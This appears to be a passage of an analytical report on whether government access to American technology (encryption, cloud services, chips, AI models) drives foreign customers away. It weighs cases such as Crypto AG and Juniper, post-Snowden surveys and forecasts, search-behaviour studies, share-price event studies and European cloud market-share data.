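The rise in the foreign share does not show a move away from American encryption. The number of foreign products fell from 805 to 546, and their share grew even though Washington had dropped most of its controls in 2000. The two teams also searched in different ways, and very few products appear in both lists. Schneier and colleagues call their total a lower bound and say they could have found dozens more. They attribute the smaller number of products to the internet, which lets one program serve customers everywhere.

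Schneier and colleagues also noticed that foreign sellers rarely mentioned the possibility of an NSA back door. This is odd, because less than three years had passed since the Snowden disclosures, and sellers outside America could have used the subject to win customers. The observation was only an impression from reading websites, and they list a proper check of the marketing as future work. Still, it counts somewhat against the idea that foreign buyers were constantly asking about the NSA.

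Schneier and colleagues mainly argue that if the United States required back doors, people who wanted to escape surveillance could easily switch to a foreign product, leaving mostly people who did not care enough to move. Criminals and other governments could then exploit the weakness against those who stayed. Under the buyer's rule, too, the customers with the most sensitive data leave first.

### The $96 billion forecast

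The most quoted figure from the period is a forecast by the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, which estimated in April 1998 that American encryption policy would cost the country's economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years (Oldfield 1998, *bytes*, in the *Independent*). A news item, *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh 1998), gives a total of $140 billion if the government also required key escrow.

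Lost sales of encryption software were a small part of this total. Metzger (1998), in *Edupage, 21 May 1998*, relays a figure of $9 billion for American makers, which is between a tenth and a quarter of the total, depending on which end of the range one uses. The rest included indirect losses, such as those of companies that would pass up cheaper networks because they were worried about security (Gillogly, 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). That may well be a real cost, but it doesn't involve foreign customers choosing foreign suppliers.

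The extra $44 billion for key escrow is almost $9 billion a year. According to the same news item, the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that compulsory escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year. The two bodies may have been counting different things, but a gap that wide suggests the estimates depended heavily on their assumptions.

The forecast covered 1998 to 2002, according to *Current Risks*, a Stanford web page on export controls. The government relaxed the rules about two years into that period, so nobody can check the forecast against events. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* says that lost sales are a poor measure of what controls cost an economy. They would be the right measure for the narrower question of whether foreigners stopped buying, but nobody recorded them.

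### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries that wanted to keep their diplomatic and military messages secret. In February 2020, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the company sell machines with weakened ciphers so that their codebreakers could read the messages. The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

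Crypto AG prospered despite the access built into its machines because its customers did not know about it, which suggests that buyers react to the access they believe exists. Swiss neutrality also helped, since governments that would never have bought a cipher machine from the CIA were happy to buy one from a company near Zurich. A customer who leaves an American provider for a neutral one today is likewise using the provider's nationality to judge the risk of access.

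Suspicion cost the company some business. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, after which the press began to ask who owned the company. The *Post* reported that several countries, including Argentina and Italy, cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran soon resumed buying. The Soviet Union and China had never been customers, because they were suspicious of the company's Western ties.

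So the countries that most needed to keep secrets from Washington had stayed away, and some of the others left when the rumours spread, but many remained customers. This fits the buyer's rule fairly well, though Iran is hard to explain. Perhaps Iranian officials thought the rumours were false, or had no better supplier available.

The Crypto AG case also makes it harder for honest companies to win customers' trust. Crypto AG denied having a secret arrangement, just as an honest seller would, so customers can't tell from a denial alone whether a seller is honest. Cybernetica's offer to prove its claim was therefore worth more than a promise, at least to customers able to examine the code.

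### Juniper

In the cases so far, buyers worried about the government for which the access was built. The American network company Juniper revealed a different problem in December 2015, when it announced that someone had planted unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. Organisations used these firewalls to encrypt traffic between their offices, and one of the unauthorised changes let an eavesdropper decrypt it.

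The intruders exploited an existing weakness. Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker cannot predict, and Juniper's software generated them with Dual EC, a method the NSA had promoted as a standard. Dual EC relies on two fixed values. Whoever chooses them can do so in a way that lets them keep a secret number linking the two, then use that number and a short stretch of output to predict later output. Cryptographers had pointed this out in 2007, and NIST advised against using the method after the Snowden disclosures.

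Juniper had replaced the standard value with its own and believed that a second random number generator made the output safe, but a programming error kept the second generator from protecting it. In 2012 intruders replaced Juniper's value with another, presumably one whose secret they knew, in effect taking over a backdoor that was already there. Outside researchers reconstructed this from the software in 2016.

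No one has proven that the NSA could read traffic protected by Juniper's original value. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that Juniper had adopted Dual EC because the Pentagon, a large customer, wanted it, and that hackers linked to China had made the 2012 change. If that is right, China benefited from a feature that Juniper had included to satisfy the US government.

This raises the chance of disclosure for a foreign customer regardless of American intentions. A Dutch hospital might trust the US government completely and still avoid a product with built-in access, because someone else might steal or replace the key. International Notes had a milder form of the same weakness. Anyone who stole the NSA's private key would have had to guess only 40 bits, as the NSA did.

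### Britain's order to Apple

Britain has since sought access from a foreign company. The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that the British government had secretly ordered Apple the month before to provide access to encrypted material that users anywhere in the world had stored in iCloud. The order, a notice under the Investigatory Powers Act, concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which only the user holds the keys to most of the data.

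Two weeks after the report, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. It did not announce any means of government access, and it challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. Customers elsewhere kept the setting. British customers without it had to rely on ordinary iCloud encryption, for which Apple holds many of the keys.

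In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that the British government had issued a new order in September, limited to British users' data. Apple said then that it still could not offer the setting to new customers in Britain.

Apple's response suggests that a global provider may prefer selling a weaker product in one country to weakening it everywhere. That choice probably protected Apple's reputation abroad, but it also left no worldwide loss of trust to measure. The narrower second order would make the same choice easier for other companies, because the affected customers would all live under the government that asked for access.

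### China and Nvidia's H20

China objected to access to Nvidia's H20 that the United States had only proposed. Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, for China to comply with American export limits. Washington blocked sales of the chip in April 2025. In May, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have a means of checking their location so that officials could detect smuggling. Washington agreed in July to let H20 sales resume. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip, and cited the American calls for tracking.

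Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors, kill switches or spyware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building them in would help hackers and hostile governments, citing the Clipper chip as a warning. The Chinese regulator published no evidence that the H20 could report its location or shut down on command.

Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20 chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025 and said large orders had not materialised because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

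It is hard to say why China punished Nvidia, even though this looks at first like the clearest commercial penalty of all. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and the H20 was a deliberately limited product. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also said publicly that the United States was not selling China its best chips and wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. The security complaint may have been sincere, a convenient reason for something Beijing wanted to do anyway, or both. It is also hard to say why Cisco lost sales in China after the Snowden disclosures.

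Either way, the regulator based its argument on the bill. As in the 1990s, when local security firms told customers that all American encryption had a back door, a proposal in Washington hurt a company that said its product had none. Location checks are also much less intrusive than access to data. A chip could report its approximate location without revealing anything about the work it does, but the regulator said little about this difference.

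### From cases to averages

These cases show that foreign rivals can advertise the absence of built-in access, as Utimaco did, and that intruders can take over a weakness already in a product, as they did at Juniper. But the cases cannot be averaged to predict the share of customers that a typical provider would lose. Most are famous because of a scandal, so the list omits access that nobody discovered and access that buyers knew about and accepted without objection. The cases also lack a comparable company that faced the same market without the access.

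Customers abroad may also react less strongly to AI providers than to sellers of encryption, for two reasons. People buy encryption to keep secrets, so built-in government access defeats its purpose, whereas a hospital that wants summaries of its records still gets them from a model whose provider is subject to US government demands. Foreign encryption was also about as good as American encryption, so customers gave up little by switching, while someone who leaves the best American AI model may have to accept a worse one. Two other differences could make the reaction stronger. A hosted model has to process what its users type in readable form, and it can be switched off from the United States, which a cipher machine could not be.

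## Surveys and forecasts: what foreign customers said they would do

The encryption disputes of the 1990s produced many anecdotes about foreign customers but little data. After the Snowden disclosures of June 2013, pollsters asked customers directly whether they were leaving American providers. By August, analysts had used one survey of 207 people as the starting point for forecasts of lost revenue ranging from $21.5 billion to $180 billion.

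### The first survey

The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit association that promotes good security practice in cloud computing, the renting of storage, software or computing power over the internet. In a July 2013 press release, it said that 56% of the members it had surveyed outside the United States were less likely to use an American provider (Cloud Security Alliance, 2013). The online survey ran from 25 June to 9 July and drew 456 responses, according to AFP's *US tech firms losing business over PRISM* (2013). The alliance had about 48,000 members, so fewer than one in a hundred took part.

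SC Media's *Overseas companies reluctant to use U.S. cloud after Snowden NSA leaks* reports that only 207 respondents lived outside the United States. Ten per cent of them, or about 21 people, said they had cancelled a project with an American provider, and 31% said the news had not changed their plans. These shares and the 56% total 97%, so all three were probably answers to a single question.

The respondents worked with cloud services for a living and answered while the story was still front-page news. People with strong feelings about it were presumably more likely to reply, and some respondents may have worked for European competitors. Even if the alliance had picked the 207 at random, the true share of cancellations could have been from about 6% to 14%.

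It is also unclear what members cancelled. AFP called it a "contract" and SC Media called it a "project", which might be a plan that nobody had paid for yet. Neither word shows how much money was involved.

### From 21 cancellations to $35 billion

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published the first forecast that August. In *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, Castro (2013) estimated how much the world outside the United States would spend on cloud services each year and what share American companies would have won without the disclosures. He then assumed a lower share and multiplied the difference by the size of the market. His low estimate for 2016 was $113.9 billion × (75% − 65%), or about $11.4 billion.

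| Year | Cloud spending outside the US | US share expected before the disclosures | US share afterwards (low loss / high loss) | Lost revenue (low / high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $75.9bn | 85% | 80% / 80% | $3.8bn / $3.8bn |
| 2015 | $84.8bn | 80% | 73% / 70% | $6.4bn / $8.5bn |
| 2016 | $113.9bn | 75% | 65% / 55% | $11.4bn / $22.8bn |
| Three years | | | | $21.5bn / $35.0bn |

The forecast is that American companies' losses abroad would grow to 10 to 20 percentage points of market share in 2016. This is usually summarised as a loss of 10 to 20% of the foreign market, but the companies would lose 13 to 27% of the foreign revenue they would otherwise have earned that year.

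Castro expected the American share to fall from 85% to 75% even without the disclosures, because foreign rivals were catching up, so an observer could not blame surveillance for a drop of that size. In his low estimate, American revenue from abroad still grows, from $60.7 billion in 2014 to $74 billion in 2016. Most of the predicted damage was therefore forgone growth, which is much harder to see than existing customers leaving.

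The weakest step is from the survey to the market shares. Castro cited the 10% of respondents who had cancelled a project and the 56% who were less likely to buy, and wrote that providers might "reasonably" expect to lose 10 to 20% of the foreign market, but he did no calculation to connect the survey figures to that estimate. If a tenth of respondents each cancelled one project, it doesn't follow that a tenth of all spending moved to other suppliers. He admitted that the data were "still thin", but the accompanying press release, ITIF's *The Economic Cost of PRISM on the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry* (2013), described the survey as a poll of "foreign consumers".

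Castro also seems to have defined the market too broadly. He took its size from forecasts by Gartner, a technology research company. One of them, reproduced in APMdigest's *Gartner Says Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market to Total $131 Billion*, put cloud spending from 2013 through 2016 at $677 billion, including $310 billion for advertising. Gartner (2016) later predicted a market of $204 billion for 2016, close to Castro's $207 billion, including $90.3 billion for advertising. A company that buys online advertisements has much less to fear from disclosure than a hospital that stores patient records. If advertising made up the same share of the market abroad, removing it would cut Castro's forecast to between $12 billion and $20 billion.

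### How $35 billion became $180 billion

Later that month *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, from the market research company Forrester, argued that the losses could be far greater. It took Castro's upper figure of $35 billion and added $10 billion for American companies that would avoid American clouds in their overseas business. It then added $35 billion for losses to cloud providers outside the United States, on the theory that customers would start to suspect other governments too, and roughly $100 billion for hosting and outsourcing, a market about three times the size of the cloud.

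Only the first two items, $45 billion in all, would have fallen on American providers. The other three-quarters would have come from cases like a Dutch hospital leaving its American cloud, avoiding the German one too, and keeping its records on its own machines. Such cases would reflect a loss of trust in every government and would not cause American companies to lose ground to foreign ones.

Forrester did not believe the figure either, and in the same article called the scenario "probably unrealistic" because most companies valued these services more than they feared surveillance and would find it expensive to leave. It advised worried customers to encrypt their data and hold the keys themselves.

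### What the 34% measured

Forrester then tested its expectations with a larger survey. It questioned businesses by telephone and online in June and July 2014, a year after the disclosures, according to Nextgov's *Foreign Tech Firms Seemingly Unfazed By NSA Surveillance Revelations* (2015). *Fears about Prism's long-term impact on cloud declared "overblown"* (2015) reports that the sample was 3,190 decision-makers in nine countries, including the United States. The figures relevant here come from the 1,668 who worked outside the United States.

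According to The Register's *Snowden didn't scare many out of US clouds says Forrester* (2015), Forrester asked respondents whether their company had "explicitly halted or reduced" its spending on American internet services in the past year "due to these security concerns". Twenty-six per cent said yes. Forrester then asked 427 people from companies that had cut back why they had moved away, and 34% cited "fear of intelligence community spying". Others mentioned local laws or said they were more comfortable with domestic suppliers.

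Press accounts of the second number differ. Nextgov reported that 34% attributed their security concerns to fear of American spying, with the rest citing other factors. SiliconANGLE (2015) multiplied 34% by 26% and concluded that 9% of foreign firms had cut back because of spying. The Register warned against this multiplication because Forrester had not explained how the two groups of respondents were related.

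The multiplication is probably sound, because the 427 people are almost certainly the same ones who said yes. They make up 25.6% of the 1,668 non-American respondents, which rounds to the 26% who said yes. About 145 of them, or 8.7% of all the non-American respondents, named fear of spying.

The meaning of the 9% is less clear. Forrester asked for "reasons", in the plural, so someone who chose local laws may also have feared spying, and some of those laws were responses to American surveillance. Forrester also described all 427 as having cut spending over concerns related to PRISM. The share of firms that cut back at least partly because of surveillance is therefore between 9% and 26%. The article on "overblown" fears quotes the Forrester report as calling the surveillance programme the biggest driver of the change, which is compatible with either end of that range.

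Distrust was far more common than withdrawal. Fifty-three per cent of non-American respondents said they would not trust American companies with any critical business data. Nextgov reports that only 8% would trust an American outsourcing company with intellectual property, and only 4% with patient records, the kind of data the Dutch hospital holds. The same people did not rate French or Indian providers, so it is unclear how much of this distrust was specific to America. Almost a third of respondents also worried about spying by other countries, including their own.

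Yet about three-quarters of the companies had not cut their spending. On average, respondents kept two-thirds of their data in-house anyway, and more than 90% said the leak had led them to use more encryption, according to Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact*. Encryption was an inexpensive hedge for stored files, so its wider use fits the buyer's rule that customers hedge before they leave.

### Comparing the forecasts

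From this survey, Forrester estimated that American cloud and outsourcing companies would lose $47 billion over three years, close to the $45 billion it had suggested for American companies in 2013. Forrester presented the result as good news because it compared the new figure with its 2013 total of $180 billion, which also included losses by companies outside the United States.

The $45 billion, however, was all cloud revenue, whereas most of the $47 billion came from traditional outsourcing, in which a company pays another firm to run its computer systems. *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) put the loss in cloud services and platforms at just over $500 million for 2014 to 2016, about 1% of the $47 billion.

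Castro's forecast covered only cloud services, so the comparable figure is the $500 million. His range of $21.5 billion to $35 billion is roughly 40 to 70 times as large. Even without the advertising, his range would be more than 20 times as large. Comparing his $35 billion with Forrester's $47 billion would instead suggest that his forecast was too low.

A quarter of companies can cut their spending with very little effect on revenue, because a customer counts as a full "yes" in the survey even if it moves only one sensitive database out of an American cloud. Castro expected American providers to earn about $218 billion from foreign cloud customers over the three years. The loss Forrester estimated is about a quarter of 1% of that, or less than half of 1% without advertising. These percentages are rough because the two estimates are based on different definitions of the market.

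Forrester's number also has weaknesses. It was partly a forecast, published in 2015 for a period that ended in 2016, and it relied on managers' accounts of their own spending. The survey question also missed companies with no American spending to halt or reduce, such as one that chose a European cloud for its first purchase in 2014. There may have been many of these companies. Castro had pointed out that providers in a fast-growing market must keep winning new customers to hold their share, so an estimate based on withdrawals could be much too low.

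### ITIF's reply

Two months after the press covered Forrester's survey, Castro and McQuinn (2015) argued in ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* that the damage had spread from the cloud to the whole American technology industry and would "likely far exceed" $35 billion. They gave no new total and did not revise the cloud forecast.

Other evidence comes from individual cases. Birst, an American software company, found that European businesses did not want their data in North America and took on a European partner to reach them. ServInt, a web host in Virginia, saw the share of its business from international customers fall from 60% to nearly 30%. The German government dropped Verizon as the internet provider for several departments. F-Secure, a Finnish company that promised never to share its users' files with governments, gained over a million users for its storage service in nine months.

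Some of these cases are persuasive, especially ServInt's, because a fall by half is hard to explain as chance. But a list of losses cannot show the average effect, because it leaves out the American hosts whose foreign business grew. Some of the losses also had other possible causes. Castro and McQuinn count Boeing's loss of a Brazilian fighter contract to Saab of Sweden, for example, although governments weigh many things when buying fighter jets. They also cite Salesforce's $124 million deficit in the quarter after the disclosures, without showing how much of it came from lost foreign sales.

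The same paper also cites a 2014 survey in which 25% of businesses in Britain and Canada planned to move company data out of the United States because of the NSA revelations. That is close to Forrester's 26%, but plans are weaker evidence than the cuts Forrester measured, which companies had already made.

ITIF and Forrester agreed more about the wider damage than their headlines suggested. A loss of $47 billion exceeds $35 billion, and if most of it was in outsourcing, the damage had spread beyond the cloud. They disagreed about the cloud itself, the part of the industry most like today's AI services, where ITIF cited individual cases and Forrester relied on a survey.

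### What people searched for and read

Companies buy AI services, but employees and private users decide what to type into them. Two studies used records of online behaviour, rather than self-reports, to test whether people became more careful after June 2013.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) tracked 282 Google search terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its largest trading partners. The terms came from a list the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, volunteers' suggestions of embarrassing searches, and Google's most popular searches of the year. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get them into trouble, for instance with the US government or a friend.

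Marthews and Tucker estimated the effect with a simple model:

search volume = β × (sensitivity of the term × after 6 June) + term effect + country effect + week effect

The last three parts remove whatever is normal for the search term, country and week, so β measures how much further sensitive searches fell than harmless ones. Outside the United States, searches for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the US government fell by about 1.9 points on an index that averaged 13. In the United States they fell by 3.3 points. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by half a point abroad and did not fall significantly in the United States.

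Marthews and Tucker found no effect when they ran the same test on 2012, as if the disclosure had happened that June, so seasonal variation is an unlikely explanation. The drop abroad was smaller in the first five weeks than over the rest of the year, perhaps because people took time to absorb the news. The measurements are not equally reliable across countries, because Google was a minor search engine in China and South Korea, and the ratings came from online workers rather than from people in each country.

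The study ends by suggesting that surveillance may harm American internet companies in foreign markets. This goes beyond the evidence, because Google publishes search volumes only as a relative index. The index can show that risky searches became a smaller share of all searches, but not whether Google lost users or whether foreigners switched to other search engines. Few people seem to have switched to DuckDuckGo, the best-known private alternative, which is also American and had only 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

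The behaviour Marthews and Tucker did observe still matters for AI. A doctor in the Dutch hospital might keep using the American model but stop asking it about certain patients. The provider's sales figures would not show that its customers were getting less out of the product.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found a similar pattern on Wikipedia. He compared views of 48 English-language articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, before and after the June 2013 disclosures. The data covered 32 months and more than 81 million page views. Average monthly views fell by 526,614, or about 19.5%. The averages alone cannot rule out other causes. Penney mentions a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures. His counts cover all readers of the English edition, so they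 do not separate foreign readers from American ones.

Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* reached a more sceptical conclusion. American searches for "privacy" on Microsoft's Bing rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after the news, while searches for the British "royal baby" rose by 1.5 points on the day of the birth that July. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by as much as 10% for a few weeks. Marthews and Tucker mention that Tor's worldwide user base grew fivefold that summer and autumn, but Preibusch attributes the September surge to cybercriminals.

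These findings conflict less than they seem to. Preibusch measured whether people took an interest in privacy or adopted new tools, both of which take effort, while not making a search takes none. But his data are almost entirely American, and the people most likely to distrust the US government lived elsewhere.

### Polls about AI, and a missing experiment

Opinion polls on AI are closer to the subject but don't measure concern about government access to AI providers. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Someone who distrusts the United States as a regulator may think it controls AI companies too little, which is almost the opposite of fearing that it controls them too much. The answers also don't show which models respondents use.

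None of the surveys above isolates government access. Forrester's respondents could cut back because of spying, local law or a preference for domestic suppliers, and a European who avoids an American provider may have all three reasons. A choice experiment could separate them. Researchers would show hospital managers pairs of imaginary AI services that differ in price, quality, the provider's home country and what a government can demand, and ask them to choose one from each pair. From many such choices, the researchers could work out how much quality a manager would give up to avoid secret data orders to an American provider, and how much to avoid the same orders to a French one. They could also vary pre-release testing separately to find out whether customers mind it.

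### European buyers in 2025

Without such an experiment, the most recent evidence is buyers' stated plans. Gartner surveyed 241 technology chiefs in Western Europe in 2025, and 61% expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local cloud providers. Gartner sells research and advice to companies choosing technology, so it has some interest in the choice looking urgent.

The 61% resembles the 56% of Cloud Security Alliance members who said in 2013 that they were less likely to use American providers. A year after that survey, 26% of Forrester's respondents said they had cut spending, and Forrester's estimate of the lost cloud revenue was tiny. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, so the ratio between their results can't be used to discount the 61%, but the comparison suggests caution about treating that figure as a forecast of sales. A company can also rely more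 on a local provider while spending more on an American one, if its total use of cloud services is growing.

The plans of 2025 may be firmer, however. In 2014, companies worried mainly about disclosure, and most addressed it with encryption. European buyers now also worry about losing access, and for many of them a backup would mean giving at least some business to a local company. Gartner's survey also predates the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.

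## Market, share-price and trade data: what foreign customers did

On 13 November 2013, five months after the first Snowden stories, Cisco reported that orders from its five largest emerging markets had fallen 21% from a year earlier. Executives at the American company, which makes much of the equipment that routes internet traffic, partly blamed the NSA. Cisco's figure measured actual orders, unlike that summer's forecasts, which started from survey answers, but the reason for the drop is harder to determine.

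### Cisco, Verizon and Brazil's fighter jets

Cisco's orders fell 30% in Russia, 25% in Brazil and 18% in each of Mexico, India and China, according to Fortune's *Cisco may now be better at seeing the future* (2013). Wolf Street's *NSA Spying Crushes US Tech Companies in Emerging Markets*, a commentator's blog post, reports that in the previous quarter Cisco's business in India had grown 19% and its orders in Brazil had been flat. In September, between the two sets of results, the *Guardian* reported that the NSA had spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company. A supplier rarely becomes uncompetitive in three months, so a sudden event probably played some part.

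The decline in China has another good explanation, however. Fortune mentions speculation that China was retaliating for American limits on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. A Chinese phone company that dropped Cisco in retaliation might have done so even if Snowden had stayed silent. IBM had also just reported a 9% fall in revenue from emerging markets, largely because of a shift in China's economic policies.

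Some of Cisco's problems were not specific to particular countries. Converge Digest lists emerging markets, telecoms carriers, and the changeover to new switches and routers as weak areas from the company's conference call. Carriers' orders fell 13%. John Chambers, the chief executive, also blamed the US government shutdown and economic uncertainty, according to UPI's *Cisco CEO blames NSA and government shutdown for stock decline* (2013). Orders from Europe rose slightly in the same autumn that the European Parliament voted to suspend the SWIFT agreement. If fear of the NSA had been the main cause, Cisco should have lost orders in Europe too.

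Robert Lloyd, Cisco's head of sales, said the revelations were "not having a material impact" but were making people "stop and then rethink decisions", as Schwartz (2013) reported in *NSA Surveillance Fallout Costs IT Industry Billions*. Cisco had forecast that its revenue would fall 8 to 10% in the next quarter. Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms* reported this as a loss of roughly 10% caused by the "Snowden effect", although carriers and the product changeover also contributed to the forecast decline.

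Later results make it less likely that a general loss of trust was the main cause. In the next quarter, orders from all emerging markets fell only 3%, although combined orders from Brazil, Russia, India and China fell 12%, according to eWeek's *Cisco Continues to Struggle in Emerging Markets*. By August 2014 business was down 23% in China and 13% in Brazil, according to Business Insider's *Everything Cisco Is Saying About Emerging Markets Is Depressing*. Customers who had only paused to think would have come back by then, but China's decline had deepened, which suggests a cause specific to China, such as the dispute over Huawei. Cisco probably lost some orders because of the leaks, but its results do not show how many.

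The German government gave a clearer signal in 2014, when it announced that it would end a contract with Verizon. The *Guardian*'s first story on the Snowden leaks, on 5 June 2013, had described an order requiring Verizon to hand over telephone records, so German officials had a specific reason to worry about this company. Under the buyer's rule, we would also expect government departments to be among the first to leave.

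Even so, Germany may have wanted a domestic supplier regardless of security concerns, and an official with both motives will naturally mention security. Castro and McQuinn, who count the contract among the costs of surveillance, also argue that other governments used anger over the NSA as "a cover" for protectionism in information technology.

Brazil's choice of Saab's fighter over Boeing's is weaker evidence. An air force depends on the seller's government for spare parts and upgrades for decades, so Brazil had reason to consider American reliability, along with price and performance, long before the leaks. The news about Petrobras may have decided a close contest, but one can infer very little from a fighter contract about whether a Brazilian hospital would stop using an American cloud.

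### What share prices can reveal

A company's share price depends on the profits that investors expect. If investors think a revelation will drive away foreign customers, the price should fall at once, before the customers leave. Economists look for such falls with an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of the news with the return it would normally have had.

Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues (2015), in *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*, applied the method to 27 press reports about companies caught up in NSA stories between June 2013 and March 2014. For each company they used the 150 trading days before the news to estimate how its shares usually moved with the market, and then calculated:

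abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is the share's usual return when the market is flat. If β is 1.2, α is zero and the market rises 1%, the share should rise 1.2%. If it rises only 0.7%, the abnormal return is −0.5%. Averaging over the 27 cases should cancel out much of the effect of unrelated news about individual companies.

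| Period | Average abnormal return | p-value, t-test | p-value, Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before the report | −0.248% | 0.164 | 0.089 |
| Day of the report | −0.273% | 0.169 | 0.289 |
| Day after | +0.118% | 0.650 | 0.876 |
| Day before and day of report together | −0.521% | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| All three days together | −0.403% | 0.170 | 0.357 |

The p-value is the probability of a fall at least this large if the reports had no effect. Researchers often want it below 0.05. The Wilcoxon test compares ranks instead of averages, so a few extreme returns affect it less.

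Sinanaj and colleagues conclude that the revelations hurt investors' confidence, citing the cumulative return up to the day of the report. That is the only result in the table with a p-value below 0.05, and it depends on including the day before the news came out. They suggest that information may have leaked early or that time zones blurred the dates, and both are possible. But if a newspaper published after the stock exchange closed, investors could first react the next day, when the average return was positive.

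The result disappears over all three days. Fourteen of the 27 returns were positive, and the median was almost exactly zero. The researchers think the companies' denials may have calmed the market. If so, investors changed their minds within a day, which suggests they did not expect a lasting loss of customers.

The p-values are also too low. They come from tests for falls only, and testing for rises as well would double 0.037 to about 0.07. More seriously, the 27 cases occurred on only 12 dates, with six on 30 December 2013 and five on 6 June. Technology shares tend to move together, so a single industry-wide fall could count as five or six separate pieces of evidence.

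The list of companies has problems too. LinkedIn appears twice, about 50 trading days apart, although the study's rule required at least 150. Huawei also appears, but its shares do not trade on any exchange, so it is unclear whose share price the study used. Several others were victims of spying rather than providers that had helped with it, including Petrobras and Belgacom, a Belgian phone company that British spies had hacked. A fall in their shares would not show whether customers punish a company for cooperating.

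So the abstract's conclusion does not follow from the tables. The leaks may still have had an effect, because the study could easily have missed one. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the three-day return of roughly −1.3% to +0.5%, and the clustering of dates would widen it. If foreign cloud customers accounted for 5% of a large company's value and a fifth of them left for good, the company's value would fall by 1%, which is inside the interval. Castro's forecast of lost cloud sales could therefore have been right without this test detecting the losses.

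Longer movements in share prices don't help much either. After the disclosures, Lawfare, a blog on national-security law, described a discussion at which a panellist pointed out that some affected companies' shares had risen in recent months while others had fallen. Over several months, too many other things affect a share price for anyone to isolate the effect of one scandal.

### European cloud market shares

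European cloud companies have lost market share at home, though they should have gained it if customers had left American providers in large numbers. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) puts their share of the European market at 29% in 2017 and 15% in 2022, and it has stayed at about that level since. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together reached 70%. The largest European companies, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

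European companies' revenue still roughly tripled, from about €3 billion in 2017 to about €9 billion in 2024. Their share of the market fell, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, attributes the American lead to scale. The American companies invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, and he thinks most European ones have settled into serving local customers with particular needs.

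The most recent European figures match Synergy's so closely that they are probably the same series quoted again. Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) reported in November that the three American companies still had more than 70% of the market. It cited a European Commission draft from June, which repeats that the European share fell from 29% to 15% and says it has stagnated since.

Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports more recent figures from Synergy for the worldwide cloud market. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share was 61%, one point lower than a year before. Distrust of America is unlikely to explain the decline, because several of the companies that gained ground were also American: Oracle's share rose from 3% to 4%, and SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time.

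Synergy's figures for European providers' market share are less precise than they look. Mission Critical's *European Cloud Providers Struggle to Reverse Market Share Losses* quotes an earlier Synergy release that put the share at the start of 2017 at 26%, not 29%. TechRadar's *European cloud market is being dominated by three big players* quotes another in which the share drops from 27% to 13%. EUISS (2025), the EU's institute for security studies, gives 22% for 2017. All of these sources show a fall, but they differ by several points on its size. Differences that large could easily hide a small shift towards European providers since 2022.

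Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud Computing Sector in Europe* (2026) adds that Synergy does not disclose its data or method and seems to leave out software that customers use over the internet. Amazon's cloud business paid for the report, but the criticism is fair. Synergy's figures may therefore omit purchases such as a hospital's subscription to an AI tool for summarising records.

The same report gives some reason to doubt that the European share has held. Cloud revenue in Europe grew about 25% a year from 2022 to 2025, according to Statista, a data company. SAP's cloud revenue grew 29% a year, but OVHcloud, Orange, IONOS and TIM managed between 11% and 19%. The companies' figures are worldwide revenues, and Statista defines the market more broadly than Synergy does, so they don't contradict the 15% share. But they suggest that much of the stability came from SAP and from new companies that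 rent out AI hardware, while several older hosts fell behind.

### What would have happened without the leaks

The leaks may have harmed American companies even though their market share rose, because it might have risen further without the leaks. If the three American companies would otherwise have reached 73% of the European market in 2024, their actual 70% share would represent a loss of about €1.8 billion in that year alone. Market-share data cannot confirm or rule out such a loss, because nobody can observe what the share would have been without the leaks.

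The figures make a very large effect hard to believe. If distrust had reduced these companies' market share by 20 percentage points, they would otherwise have held 90%, leaving 10% for all European, Asian and smaller American companies combined.

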